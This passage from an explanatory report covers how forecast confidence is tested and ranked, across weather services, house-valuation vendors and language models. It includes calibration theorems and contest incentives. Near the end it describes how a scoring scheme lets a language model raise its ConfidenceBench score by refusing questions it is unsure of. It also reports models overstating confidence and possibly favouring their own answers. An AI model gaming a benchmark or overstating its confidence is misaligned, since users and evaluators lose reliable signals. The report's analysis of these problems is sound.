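MicroDuet, from the team MicroEnsemble, led for both forecast weeks in both periods. It uses machine learning to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, partly by adjusting for bias estimated from past errors. It was significantly better than the uncorrected forecasts for all three variables. The best model that used no physics-based forecast, one of ECMWF's own, was clearly better than the uncorrected forecasts only for precipitation.

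By the end of the first year, ECMWF counted more than 45 teams from over 20 countries, and the number of models with positive skill had continued to grow. ECMWF's analysis for its advisory board in August 2026 found that most of the growth came from new entrants, while the number of skilful models among regular competitors stayed fairly stable. Skill was also especially high during recent heatwaves and the current phase of the El Niño cycle, which were probably easier to predict. These findings suggest a different explanation from that of Talib and colleagues, who had taken the early growth as a sign that teams were improving their models.

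After a transition from September to November 2026, ECMWF will expand the test to include tropical storms and the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical rain that moves around the globe. ECMWF treats the oscillation's phases as unranked categories, so it will score them with a Brier skill score over all the categories instead of the ranked probability skill score (RPSS).

### Commercial rankings and advertising

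ForecastWatch, an American company that Floehr founded in 2003, compares forecasts from more than 50 providers with readings from over 2,400 weather stations. ForecastWatch (2026) announced its first annual awards on 3 August. It charges no entry fee and doesn't sell places in the ranking. But some of its customers are weather companies, and it offers to help them "prove accuracy" and compare themselves with competitors. It therefore has a commercial reason to please the companies it ranks, but also a reason to protect its reputation for independence.

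Microsoft won the consumer award for forecasts one to seven days ahead in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. For days 8 to 14, Foreca won in North America and Asia-Pacific, and Pelmorex won in Europe. The consumer awards cover "all metrics", which ForecastWatch defines as high temperature, low temperature and wind. The business awards cover the same three measures separately. None of these awards is based on stated probabilities, so a winner's forecasts of a 70% chance of rain could still be badly calibrated.

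ForecastWatch converts each provider's average error to a score from 0 to 100, using errors from 2021 to 2024 as a fixed scale. A perfect forecast scores 100, an error at the 5th percentile scores 92, the median error scores 72, and an error at the 90th percentile scores 40. Scores between these points are interpolated linearly. For example, if the 5th-percentile error were 2.0°F and the median were 3.0°F, an error of 2.5°F would score 82.

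Floehr explains the choice in Meteorological Technology International, a trade magazine. If the company recalculated the scale every year, a provider's score could fall even though its forecasts had improved, because others had improved more. An earlier system averaged each provider's ranks across several measures, and in about 44% of the combined categories the winner had a lower accuracy score than a provider it beat.

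Scores can drop when the weather is hard to predict, as ForecastWatch says in its own explanation of the method, and by the same logic they can rise in an easy year. Floehr therefore goes too far in arguing that a rising score means the forecasts have improved. A skill score against climatology would correct for some of the variation in difficulty, but Floehr rejected the usual skill scores because they put the strongest providers only in the fifties to seventies.

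Vendors often claim a broader win than the test supports. ForecastWatch gave Atmospheric G2 the North American business award for daily high temperatures, while CFAN won for low temperatures and DTN for wind. Two days later, Atmospheric G2 (2026) announced in a headline that ForecastWatch had named it the most accurate business forecaster in North America, with no mention of high temperatures.

Two companies have claimed to be the world's most accurate forecast provider for the same years. Microsoft (2023) called itself the most accurate global provider, citing a ForecastWatch analysis of the first half of 2022, and Microsoft (2024) repeated the claim, citing a report on 2023. The Weather Company (2025), which owns The Weather Channel's digital services, claimed to have been the most accurate in the world every year since 2017. It cited a ForecastWatch report covering 2021 to 2024 and disclosed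 in a footnote that it had commissioned the report.

Both claims could rest on correct calculations, because The Weather Company's report counted how often each provider came first on 84 measures for up to 14 days ahead, while Microsoft's 2022 analysis covered one to five days. Counting first places ignores how large each lead is. A provider that narrowly wins 50 measures and does badly on the other 34 would beat one that comes a close second on all 84. A buyer needs to know which measure, period and region a claim covers, and who paid for the analysis.

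### What other AI vendors could copy

The methods of weather verification are easier to copy than the conditions that make them work:

| | Rain forecasts | House valuations | Language-model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an outcome arrives | Every day at every station | When the house sells | Often only when somebody grades the answer |
| Who provides it | A public weather station | A buyer and a seller | An answer key or an expert |
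| Is the event the same for every vendor? | Yes, if the hours and threshold match | No, it depends on each vendor's estimate | No, it depends on each model's answer |
| Can outsiders collect the forecasts? | Yes, from public websites | Usually only customers can | Yes, but they vary with the prompt and from run to run |

The number of outcomes makes the largest practical difference. Bickel and colleagues had about half a million cases for each provider and lead time, while a lender in a rural county may see 30 relevant sales in a year. Their cases weren't independent, since one storm can bring rain to dozens of stations, but even a small fraction of them would give a much more reliable result than 30 sales.

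Weather vendors can't influence the outcomes they forecast. An online valuation, by contrast, may affect the sale price, because a buyer who has seen it may offer a similar amount. The valuation would then look more accurate than it was. A language-model vendor can't change a historical fact, but the answer may have been in its model's training data.

Public outcomes also let outsiders check a powerful company's forecasts without its help. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, showing that Google DeepMind's model had predicted hurricane tracks in 2026 more accurately than any other publicly available forecast. The figures measure errors in the storms' predicted positions, not stated confidence, but outsiders could check probabilities for the same storms in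 a similar way.

House valuations could come closest to matching the way weather forecasts are verified. Where sale prices are public, AVM vendors could send their estimates and confidence scores to a central body every month, and that body could compare them with later sales. It would be safer for this body to evaluate the vendors, as WMO's lead centres do for wave forecasts, than to let vendors report their own results. It would also have to publish each vendor's accuracy, because confidence scores can be well calibrated even when the estimates are poor. MISMO's public material on the Common Confidence Score describes no such exchange. AVM vendors also have no duty to one another comparable to that of weather centres, which must follow WMO's rules or risk losing their designation.

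The AI Weather Quest is a good pattern for testing language models on questions about future events, such as elections or company results. Every vendor can give probabilities for the same list of outcomes before a deadline, and nobody can train on the answers. But most people ask language models to explain a contract, summarise a document or fix a program, and many of these answers are never settled by a later event. A model that is well calibrated on elections may not be well calibrated on contracts, so a tester has to pay experts to grade a sample of these answers. Vendors can dispute those grades more easily than they can dispute a rain gauge reading.

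## Acting on a stated confidence

A lender that knows a valuation has exactly a 79% chance of being within 10% still has to decide whether to order an appraisal. That decision depends on how much the appraisal and a bad valuation would each cost. Meteorologists have studied such decisions since the 1920s, and their rule applies equally well to house valuations and chatbot answers.

### The cost-loss rule

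Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, sets out the simplest version. A precaution costs C whether or not the bad event happens. Without the precaution, the user loses L if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the event has probability q, going without costs q × L on average, so the user should take the precaution when:

q > C / L

For winter road gritting, Richardson cites an estimated ratio of 0.125, so a council should grit when the chance of ice exceeds 12.5%. He cites lower estimates for raisin drying (0.03), orchards (0.02 to 0.05) and loading extra fuel onto aircraft (0.01 to 0.12). Many users should therefore protect themselves against events that probably won't happen.

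The rule also works when the precaution is imperfect, provided L counts only the part of the loss the precaution prevents. Users who particularly fear a large loss should act at a lower probability than C / L.

### A $600 appraisal

Suppose an appraisal costs $600, and a valuation that is off by more than 10% costs the lender an average of $4,000, which an appraisal would entirely prevent. The appraisal is worth buying if the chance of such an error is above 600 / 4,000, or 15%, so the lender should skip it only when the valuation has at least an 85% chance of being within 10%.

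Suppose a vendor returns a score of 92. A lender who reads this as a 92% chance expects skipping the appraisal to cost 0.08 × $4,000 = $320, which is $280 less than the appraisal. But if the 92 is 100 minus the forecast standard deviation, the true chance is about 79%. Skipping the appraisal then costs 0.21 × $4,000 = $840, which is $240 more than the appraisal. Over 1,000 such loans, the lender loses $240,000 instead of saving the expected $280,000.

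A misstated probability does harm only if it changes the decision, and the harm depends on how far the true probability is from the threshold:

| Stated chance | True chance | What the lender does | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | Skips the appraisal | None |
| 86% | 84% | Skips the appraisal | $40 |
| 92% | 79% | Skips the appraisal | $240 |
| 80% | 92% | Orders the appraisal | $280 |

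The last row shows that an overly cautious score can cost as much as an exaggerated one.

The threshold depends on the accuracy of the lender's cost figures. If an appraisal prevents only three quarters of the $4,000 loss, the ratio rises to 20%, and skipping the appraisal at 79% costs just $30 more on average than ordering it. The $4,000 is also an average over misses of every size. If one vendor's misses are larger and cost $6,000 on average, its valuations need a 90% chance of being within 10% before the lender can skip the appraisal. The lender can therefore be justified in making different decisions for two vendors with the same Common Confidence Score.

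### Why one league table can't serve every buyer

Suppose vendors E and F both score the same 1,000 valuations, of which 200 are off by more than 10%. Both are perfectly calibrated:

- Vendor E gives 500 valuations a 98% chance of being within 10% and the other 500 a 62% chance.
- Vendor F gives 900 valuations about an 88% chance and the other 100 a 10% chance.

Vendor E is good at finding safe valuations, and vendor F is good at finding terrible ones. Vendor F has the better Brier score (0.106 versus 0.128), so a ranking by that score would put it first.

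The next table shows what appraisals and bad valuations together would cost three lenders. Each pays $600 for an appraisal, but they lose different amounts when a valuation is bad. The "best fixed policy" is the cheaper of appraising every house and appraising none.

| Loss from a bad valuation | Confidence needed to skip | Best fixed policy | Using vendor E | Using vendor F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
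| $12,000 | 95% | $600,000 | $420,000 | $600,000 |
| $4,000 | 85% | $600,000 | $340,000 | $500,000 |
| $1,200 | 50% | $240,000 | $240,000 | $192,000 |

The first lender gains nothing from vendor F because even F's safest valuations are too risky for it to accept without an appraisal. The third lender gains nothing from vendor E because even E's riskiest valuations are worth accepting.

Relative economic value puts such savings on a common scale. Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, applied it to the European weather centre's probability forecasts. The formula is:

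Relative value = (expense of best fixed policy − expense with the forecasts) / (expense of best fixed policy − expense with perfect foresight)

With perfect foresight, each lender would appraise only the 200 bad valuations, for $120,000. For the lender that loses $4,000, vendor E's relative value is (600 − 340) / (600 − 120) = 0.54, in thousands of dollars before dividing, and vendor F's is 0.21. For the lender that loses $12,000, E's is 0.38 and F's is 0. For the lender that loses $1,200, E's is 0 and F's is 0.40.

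Vendor E is worth more to any lender whose cost-loss ratio is between 2% and 25%, while vendor F is worth more between 25% and 90%. Richardson notes that the Brier skill score equals the overall value of the forecasts to a group of users whose ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Vendor F is worth more over most of that range, which explains the Brier scores, but real users tend to have low ratios.

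Forecasts with a low skill score can still be valuable to some users. ECMWF's five-day forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, an event that happened about 2% of the time, had a Brier skill score of only 0.06. Yet the forecasts' relative value reached about 0.6 for users with very low cost-loss ratios. If a tester had published only the skill score, the forecasts would have looked almost useless to these users, who benefited most from them.

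Relative value also shows what buyers lose when a vendor reports only a yes or no. In Richardson's example, a single forecast of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall five days ahead had a relative value of up to 0.4 for users with a ratio near 0.3, but none for users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probabilities helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose their own threshold.

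For the same reason, a vendor shouldn't adjust its probabilities to suit one kind of customer. CAWCR says that deliberately forecasting a rare event too often may be justified when a miss is expensive, as with fog at airports. That makes sense for yes-or-no forecasts, but if the forecast is a probability, an airport can act on a 5% chance of fog while a motorist ignores anything below 50%.

If a tester publishes counts like those in the WMO's reliability tables, each buyer can use its own costs to work out which vendor would save it the most. The tester doesn't need to know every buyer's costs.

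### Choosing the most confident vendor

Some lenders use several AVMs in a cascade. In a fixed-order cascade, the lender tries one model first and moves to the next if the first returns no value or too low a score. In a score-based cascade, it gets several valuations and takes the one with the highest score. Companies that use several language models can route questions in similar ways.

Choosing the highest score works well if the vendors are honest. Suppose that for each house, vendors G and H each have an 85%, 75% or 65% chance of being within 10%. The three chances are equally common, and each vendor's chance is independent of the other's. Either vendor alone would be within 10% for 75% of houses. The table shows the results when a lender always takes the valuation with the higher score and splits ties evenly. Vendor G is honest throughout.

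| Vendor H | Share of selections H wins | Average stated confidence of selected valuations | Selected valuations within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as G, honest | 50% | 79% | 79% |
| As accurate as G, overstates by 12 points | 89% | 88% | 77% |
| 10 points less accurate, honest | 22% | 76% | 76% |
| 10 points less accurate, overstates by 25 points | 89% | 91% | 68% |

In the last row, the lender would have done better with vendor G alone. Vendor H wins eight selections in nine, although G's valuations are more accurate and its stated confidence is honest. The valuations the lender selects have an average stated confidence of 91% but are within 10% only 68% of the time. If the lender first converts H's scores into observed frequencies, it gets the result in the third row instead.

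Even that doesn't fully solve the problem, because selection makes honest scores too high as well. Suppose half of all houses are easy, with a 90% chance that any vendor's estimate is within 10%, and half are hard, with a 60% chance. Five vendors each independently recognise the type of house correctly 80% of the time. A calibrated vendor should state 84% when it thinks a house is easy and 66% when it thinks it is hard.

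A lender that takes the highest of the five scores will see 84% for about five houses in six, but those valuations will be within 10% only 78% of the time. A single vendor mistakes a hard house for an easy one 20% of the time, but at least one of the five does so 67% of the time. This is a form of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who overestimated most. A cascade that queries the vendors in a fixed order and stops at the first 84% has the same problem.

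Real vendors often use the same sales records, so their mistakes are less independent than in this example and the effect is probably smaller. A lender can measure the effect by keeping a separate record of the valuations its cascade selects. The lender should also look at the scores it rejected, since four low scores are good evidence that the fifth is too high.

The problem may occur more often as the Common Confidence Score spreads. Chrisman Commentary predicts that investors will set a confidence threshold and buy loans that score above it. Using the same threshold for every vendor is convenient, but it admits more loans from vendors that overstate their confidence, and still more if lenders can try several vendors until one scores the loan above the threshold.

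A company might send each question to a cheap language model and pass it to a stronger one only if the cheap model's confidence is low. The cost-loss rule gives the threshold. Suppose the stronger model costs five cents more per question, a wrong answer costs $1, and the stronger model is wrong 4% of the time. Passing a question on is worthwhile when the cheap model's chance of error exceeds 4% + 5% = 9%, which means its chance of being right is below 91%. If the cheap model's stated confidence is 95% on nearly every question, the company will almost never use the stronger model, even on questions where the cheap model's actual chance of being right is far below 91%.

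A company might instead ask two models and take the more confident answer. In Sánchez's test on documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated higher confidence than Claude Fable 5 but was right less often, so a company doing this would usually have taken the less accurate model's answer.

Letting one model rate both answers may not help. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured models' confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. Only one option can be right, so the four figures should add up to 100%. Their sum averaged about 135% to 243%, depending on the method, when the user had supplied the answer, and 198% to 315% when the answer appeared to be the model's own. A model that compares its own answer with a competitor's may therefore unfairly favor its own.

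### What readers infer without a number

The cost-loss rule assumes that people take a probability at face value and compare it with a threshold. Often they see no probability and have to judge a model's confidence from its prose.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well people can judge whether a model's answer is right. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025). Its 301 participants each read 40 answers from older OpenAI or Google models and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities, which participants couldn't see.

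The models' token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Participants who read the models' normal explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Participants gave lower estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". When the wording matched the model's token probability, their estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. However, the researchers got this second result by showing people a mixture of wordings and afterwards keeping only the responses where the wording happened to match, not by testing matched explanations on a new group.

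Judging the model more accurately didn't help participants give better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39%. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is little help to someone with no better way to find the right one, but a lender can order an appraisal.

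### Does showing a number help?

Showing people a confidence number only slightly changes how accurate they think an answer is. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer came with a confidence percentage (85% or 30%), a "high" or "low" confidence label, confident or cautious wording, or no indicator. On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62, though these figures combine percentages with the other kinds of indicator.

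Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. But trust fell more after a high-confidence indicator (0.57 points on average) than after a low-confidence one (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable because confident mistakes damage trust so much. Caution may protect a vendor's reputation, but the lending example shows that understated confidence also does harm. We can't tell from the experiment which effect matters more, because participants saw a single screenshot and made no decision that had consequences for them.

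One reason for the weak effect may be that people disagree about what the number means. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but a vendor can avoid the confusion by stating beside the number what it is the probability of.

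Most of the eight preferred percentages to labels such as "high" because percentages seemed more exact, but they aren't always more accurate. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a language model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to give a number, but in only 14% when it could answer in words.

The number can also affect how confident people are in their own decisions. In an experiment with about 208 participants, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that this confidence was about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. An overconfident system can therefore make its users slightly overconfident too.

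Experiments that measured decisions have had mixed results on whether confidence scores help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with a language model's help. The model was right on four and wrong on four, and participants could search the web. Those who saw a single confidence score for each of the model's answers got 62% right, and those who saw none got 66%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and with only 48 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

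Highlighting the individual words the model was unsure of unexpectedly increased how often people agreed with it, from 67% to 73%, but did not make them more accurate. More detail about uncertainty can evidently make people trust a model more.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions together with AI and found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations mattered more, and those that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

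*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence in favour of showing confidence. In the first experiment, 445 participants made judgements such as whether a student would pass a course or a borrower was a good credit risk. People who saw the AI's prediction with its uncertainty decided more accurately than those who saw only the prediction. In a second experiment, several ways of displaying the uncertainty had similar benefits.

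The researchers gave these participants an unusually good signal by using the known right answers to make sure that the uncertainty was high when the AI was wrong. No vendor can do this for a new case. The single score that Villavicencio and colleagues showed was the language model's own stated confidence. The two studies also differed in their tasks and displays, but the simplest way to reconcile them is that confidence scores help people only when the scores are good. Weather research is consistent with this. Marusich and colleagues cite several studies in which people made better decisions with a well-calibrated chance of rain than with a plain yes or no.

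### Can people learn to correct a vendor?

People can learn to correct for a miscalibrated confidence score if they find out quickly whether the AI's answer was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 participants an AI's answer and its confidence, and asked them to judge whether the answer was right. The question was which colour had the most dots, but the numbers were equal, so the confidence was the only useful clue. Participants saw the result after each of 50 trials.

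| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People using the overconfident AI learned to distrust moderately high confidence numbers and became as accurate as the group using the standard AI. When higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. People can apparently learn that a vendor overstates its AI's confidence, but many don't learn that the confidence scale is reversed.

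These conditions were much easier than real ones. Someone who used the AI's confidence perfectly could have judged about 97% of its answers correctly, far more than real scores allow. Participants also got 50 results in about nine minutes, while a loan officer may wait months for one sale price and may never learn what a refinanced house would have sold for. A lender should therefore not expect its staff to learn how to read each vendor's scores. It can use recorded outcomes to translate the scores and build the appraisal threshold into its software.

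Training people to make their own judgements is a different goal and may call for a different stated confidence. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that images of blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with an AI that was right about 94% of the time, then worked without it. One group saw the AI's original, overly cautious probabilities, another saw well-calibrated ones, and a third saw only its yes-or-no predictions.

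Only the group that saw the overly cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with its calibration error (the reliability term of the Brier score) falling from about 0.06 to 0.04. Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in all three groups. The novices had begun by giving extreme probabilities far too often, and the calibrated AI, which was usually right, gave extreme probabilities too. The novices may have learned only to be less extreme from the cautious AI, which would be the wrong lesson for people who are already too cautious. The result doesn't justify giving lenders understated scores, because the novices weren't using the AI's probabilities when the researchers tested them.

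## How a vendor can score well without being informative

### The same number for every house

Suppose an AVM's estimates fall within 10% of the sale price for 79% of houses, and the vendor gives every estimate a confidence of 79%. Like vendor A in the table of ten houses, this vendor is perfectly calibrated but gives a lender no help in choosing which houses to appraise. The vendor needs only its past hit rate to produce these scores. Kennedy's simplest version of a universal score comes close to this, because it gives every house in an area that area's hit rate.

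A vendor can disguise a constant score with random variation. If it tosses a coin to give each house a score of 77% or 81%, about 79% of the estimates at each score will be within 10%. With 500 houses at each score, chance typically moves the observed frequency by about two points, so a calibration test would probably find nothing wrong. The AUROC would still be about 0.5, which shows that the scores contain no information.

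A miscalibrated forecast can be far more useful than a calibrated one. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives the example of weather that alternates between dry and wet days. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. One who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet day is miscalibrated but scores 0.01.

Checking calibration separately on different groups of cases can expose a constant forecast, if the tester picks the right groups. In another of their examples, two dry days always follow two wet ones, and vice versa. A constant 50% forecast of rain is calibrated overall, and also on odd-numbered and even-numbered days checked separately. But it fails on days that follow two dry ones, because it always rains then.

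### Passing a calibration test by randomizing

A constant forecast stays calibrated only if the forecaster knows the long-run frequency and that frequency holds steady. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing the long-run frequency. Each day, their forecaster states a chance of rain and then sees whether it rains. It knows nothing about meteorology, yet it passes even if an opponent who wants it to fail chooses the weather.

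If the forecaster doesn't randomize, the opponent can make the forecasts miscalibrated by making it rain whenever the stated chance is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Every day with a stated 30% is then wet, and every day with a stated 70% is dry. Randomizing prevents this because the opponent has to choose the weather before it knows which number the forecaster will draw.

One simple strategy is to choose at random between two neighbouring percentages, the lower of which has been too low and the higher too high. Suppose it has rained on 45 of the 100 days given a 40% chance, and on 45 of the 100 days given a 50% chance. For the next day, the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%. Rain would worsen the record at 40% but improve it at 50%, and a dry day would do the opposite. Because the opponent can't predict the coin, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel whatever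 the weather. The forecaster can always find such a pair, or a percentage whose record is exactly right, because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low.

Foster and Vohra's later survey gives a more abstract proof. If the forecaster knew how the opponent picked the weather, it could calculate the chance of rain and round it to the nearest of several evenly spaced values. Over a long test, the observed frequencies would then be within about one step of the stated ones. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies, and the minimax theorem of game theory implies that it also has a single randomized strategy that works against all of them.

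The guarantee holds only in the long run. The proof requires the number of steps to be much smaller than the cube root of the number of forecasts. That means far more than 1,000 forecasts for steps of ten points, and far more than a million for steps of one point. The forecaster also has to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. An AVM vendor that scores 1,000 houses in one batch can't do this, so it would have to rely on its past hit rate.

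### Other tests of a single forecaster

In 2003, Sandroni showed that an auditor can't reliably catch an ignorant forecaster by replacing calibration with another test, if that test has two reasonable properties. It must reach a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts, and it must almost always pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are. As Foster and Vohra explain, an ignorant forecaster has a randomized strategy that passes any such test just as reliably, however the outcomes turn out.

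For example, in a one-day test, a forecaster who says there is a 50% chance of rain might know the true probability whether or not it rains, so the test has to pass the forecaster either way. Longer tests can be stricter, but the same minimax argument applies to them. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat the secret test as a random choice among tests it knows.

In a related result, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a randomizing forecaster can eventually pass every subgroup check that a computer program could carry out, including the one for days that follow two dry days. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the impossibility result to tests that may take forever to pass a forecaster, provided the tests use only its forecasts and the actual outcomes.

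Relaxing these assumptions lets a tester do better:

- A tester who can see the forecasting program itself can also check what it would have forecast if events had gone differently. Tests exist that an ignorant forecaster can't pass under these conditions, but they may take extremely long to reject it.
- The tester can accept a risk of failing someone who knows the truth. Feinberg and Lambert (2011), in *Mostly Calibrated*, describe a calibration test that ignorant forecasters can't manipulate. It fails an informed forecaster only under a set of true probabilities that is small in a technical sense.
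- The test can require too much computation. Fortnow and Vohra devised one based on outcomes that spell out a large number followed by its factors. An ignorant forecaster could be sure of passing only if it could factor such numbers, a problem whose difficulty many encryption systems depend on.

### Testing forecasters against each other

Comparing forecasters gives the tester much more power. Suppose firms J and K each attach a confidence to the same 1,000 price estimates:

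| Houses | Firm J | Firm K | Estimates within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 79% | 95% | 95% |
| 500 | 79% | 63% | 63% |

Both firms are perfectly calibrated when tested alone. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) propose a cross-calibration test, which groups cases by the combination of forecasts they received, as the table does. Firm J fails this test in both rows, and firm K passes in both. Feinberg and Stewart prove that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass in the long run, whatever its rivals do. An ignorant forecaster tested beside it will fail, except, as before, under a set of true probabilities that is small in a technical sense.

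Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) proposed a different comparison, in which the tester multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to what actually happened and picks the forecaster with the larger product. This is equivalent to picking the forecaster with the better logarithmic score. After 100 houses, K's product would typically be about 5,000 times J's, and J's would be larger only about 1% of the time.

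This comparison can't show that every competitor is ignorant, because it always produces a winner. A stricter version of Feinberg and Stewart's test can do somewhat better, because two ignorant forecasters who randomize independently will almost never both pass, though it may also fail a forecaster who knows the truth. If the two ignorant forecasters coordinate, they can act as one forecaster and both pass. Similarly, if several vendors all stated the same industry-wide hit rate, comparing them with one another would show nothing.

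Cross-calibration also needs a lot of data. Two vendors with ten score levels each can produce 100 combinations, and each combination needs enough sales to measure how often the event occurs. The vendors must also state probabilities for the same event, but AVM vendors normally state confidence in their own estimates.

### What follows for an audit

The theorems imply that passing a calibration test doesn't prove a vendor can tell good estimates from bad ones. A more elaborate pass-or-fail test of the same record won't prove it either, unless the auditor relaxes one of the assumptions above.

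A proper score doesn't provide a pass mark, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the cases are, which the auditor doesn't know. Firm J's Brier score of 0.166 would be the best possible if every estimate had the same 79% chance of being right, but K's score of 0.140 shows that a better one was achievable. An auditor should therefore compare vendors with each other and with a constant forecast on the same cases. If a vendor can't beat the constant forecast, the auditor has no evidence that its stated confidence is informative.

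Calibration still has some value. Firm J's 79% is correct on average, so a lender that believes it won't be misled about the overall risk. Failing a calibration test is also strong evidence against a vendor. The theorems don't show that ignorant forecasters can match informed ones on a proper score, or that vendors use randomized strategies in practice.

### When only first place pays

A proper score rewards honesty if a vendor wants the best expected score, but one that only wants to finish first may do better by exaggerating its confidence. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled two forecasters who each wanted both a good score and a bonus for beating the other. The more they cared about winning, the more reason they had to state extreme probabilities.

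*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example that also works for house valuations. Two vendors, L and M, each state their confidence in the same estimate. L believes the estimate has an 80% chance of being within 10% of the sale price, and expects M to say 90%. If L honestly says 80%, it gets a better Brier score than M only if the estimate is outside that range. If L says 95%, it gets the better score whenever the estimate is within it.

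Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Their repair is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With two vendors, L's chance of winning is:

Chance = ½ + ½ × (M's squared error − L's squared error)

| Contest | L states | L's chance if the estimate is a hit | L's chance if it is a miss | L's overall chance, by its own belief |
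|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score wins | 80% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Best score wins | 95% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Lottery | 80% | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| Lottery | 95% | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% |

Under the lottery, forecasters do best by reporting honestly, but the winner is almost random. For tests with many cases, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each case and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the cases are independent, the best forecaster becomes nearly certain to win as the number of cases grows. But the randomness means that many more cases are needed. If firms J and K reported as in the earlier table, comparing their Brier scores directly would pick K 95% of the time after about 60 houses, while the lotteries would need about 4,100 houses to do the same.

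Vendors can still have a reason to exaggerate when they are scored on many cases. Suppose six vendors all know that each of 100 estimates has an 80% chance of being within 10%. If all six say 80%, they tie, and each has a 17% chance of winning a random tie-break. If one says 81% instead, it wins outright whenever at least 81 estimates are within 10%, which happens 46% of the time. Its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0001.

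Andrew Landgraf took this approach when winning a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. Landgraf modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

A tester can avoid the lottery by rewarding each vendor according to its own score. It could also publish the scores with their margins of error and decline to name a winner when the leaders are too close to separate. The tester then loses the publicity of a single prize, and vendors may still advertise a first place that the data don't support.

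### Declining hard cases

Vendors can also improve their results by choosing which cases to answer. Suppose an AVM has a 90% chance of being within 10% for 700 houses and a 53% chance for another 300. If it values all of them, its hit rate is 79%. If it returns no value for the 300 difficult houses, its hit rate rises to 90%, although none of its estimates has improved.

Brannen (2022) warns in *How to Identify the Best AVM* that some vendors may trade coverage for better accuracy figures. But Ulch argues in *A Lender's Guide to the Top 3 AVM Testing Methods* that an AVM shouldn't return a value unless its confidence is high. Vendors may also sell different products for different needs. ICE lists one AVM with confidence scores from 80 to 99 and another, tuned for maximal coverage, with scores from 1 to 99. Comparing their hit rates on the houses each one values would partly measure this design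 choice.

The remedy is to score every case and assign a default answer and probability when a vendor declines, but the default has to suit the scoring rule. *ConfidenceBench* scores a refusal as a random guess, so a calibrated model that is 60% sure of its answer would improve its expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.1875 by refusing. Refusing would help whenever the model's chance of being right is between 25% and 75%.

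The combined score fixes this by also rewarding correct answers. Refusing then improves the score only when the model's chance of being right is below 25%, where a random guess would be better.

For an AVM, the default could be the last sale price updated with a local price index, and its confidence could be the past hit rate of such estimates. If that hit rate is 40%, a vendor gains under the combined score by declining only the houses where its own estimate has less than a 40% chance of being a hit.

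However, default scores can penalize refusals that customers want. A lender may prefer no value to a doubtful one, and a company may want its language model to refuse dangerous requests. The tester can reduce this problem by leaving out questions that a safety policy would plausibly block, provided it does so before seeing any answers. It should also publish how often each vendor declined.

### Learning the sale price early

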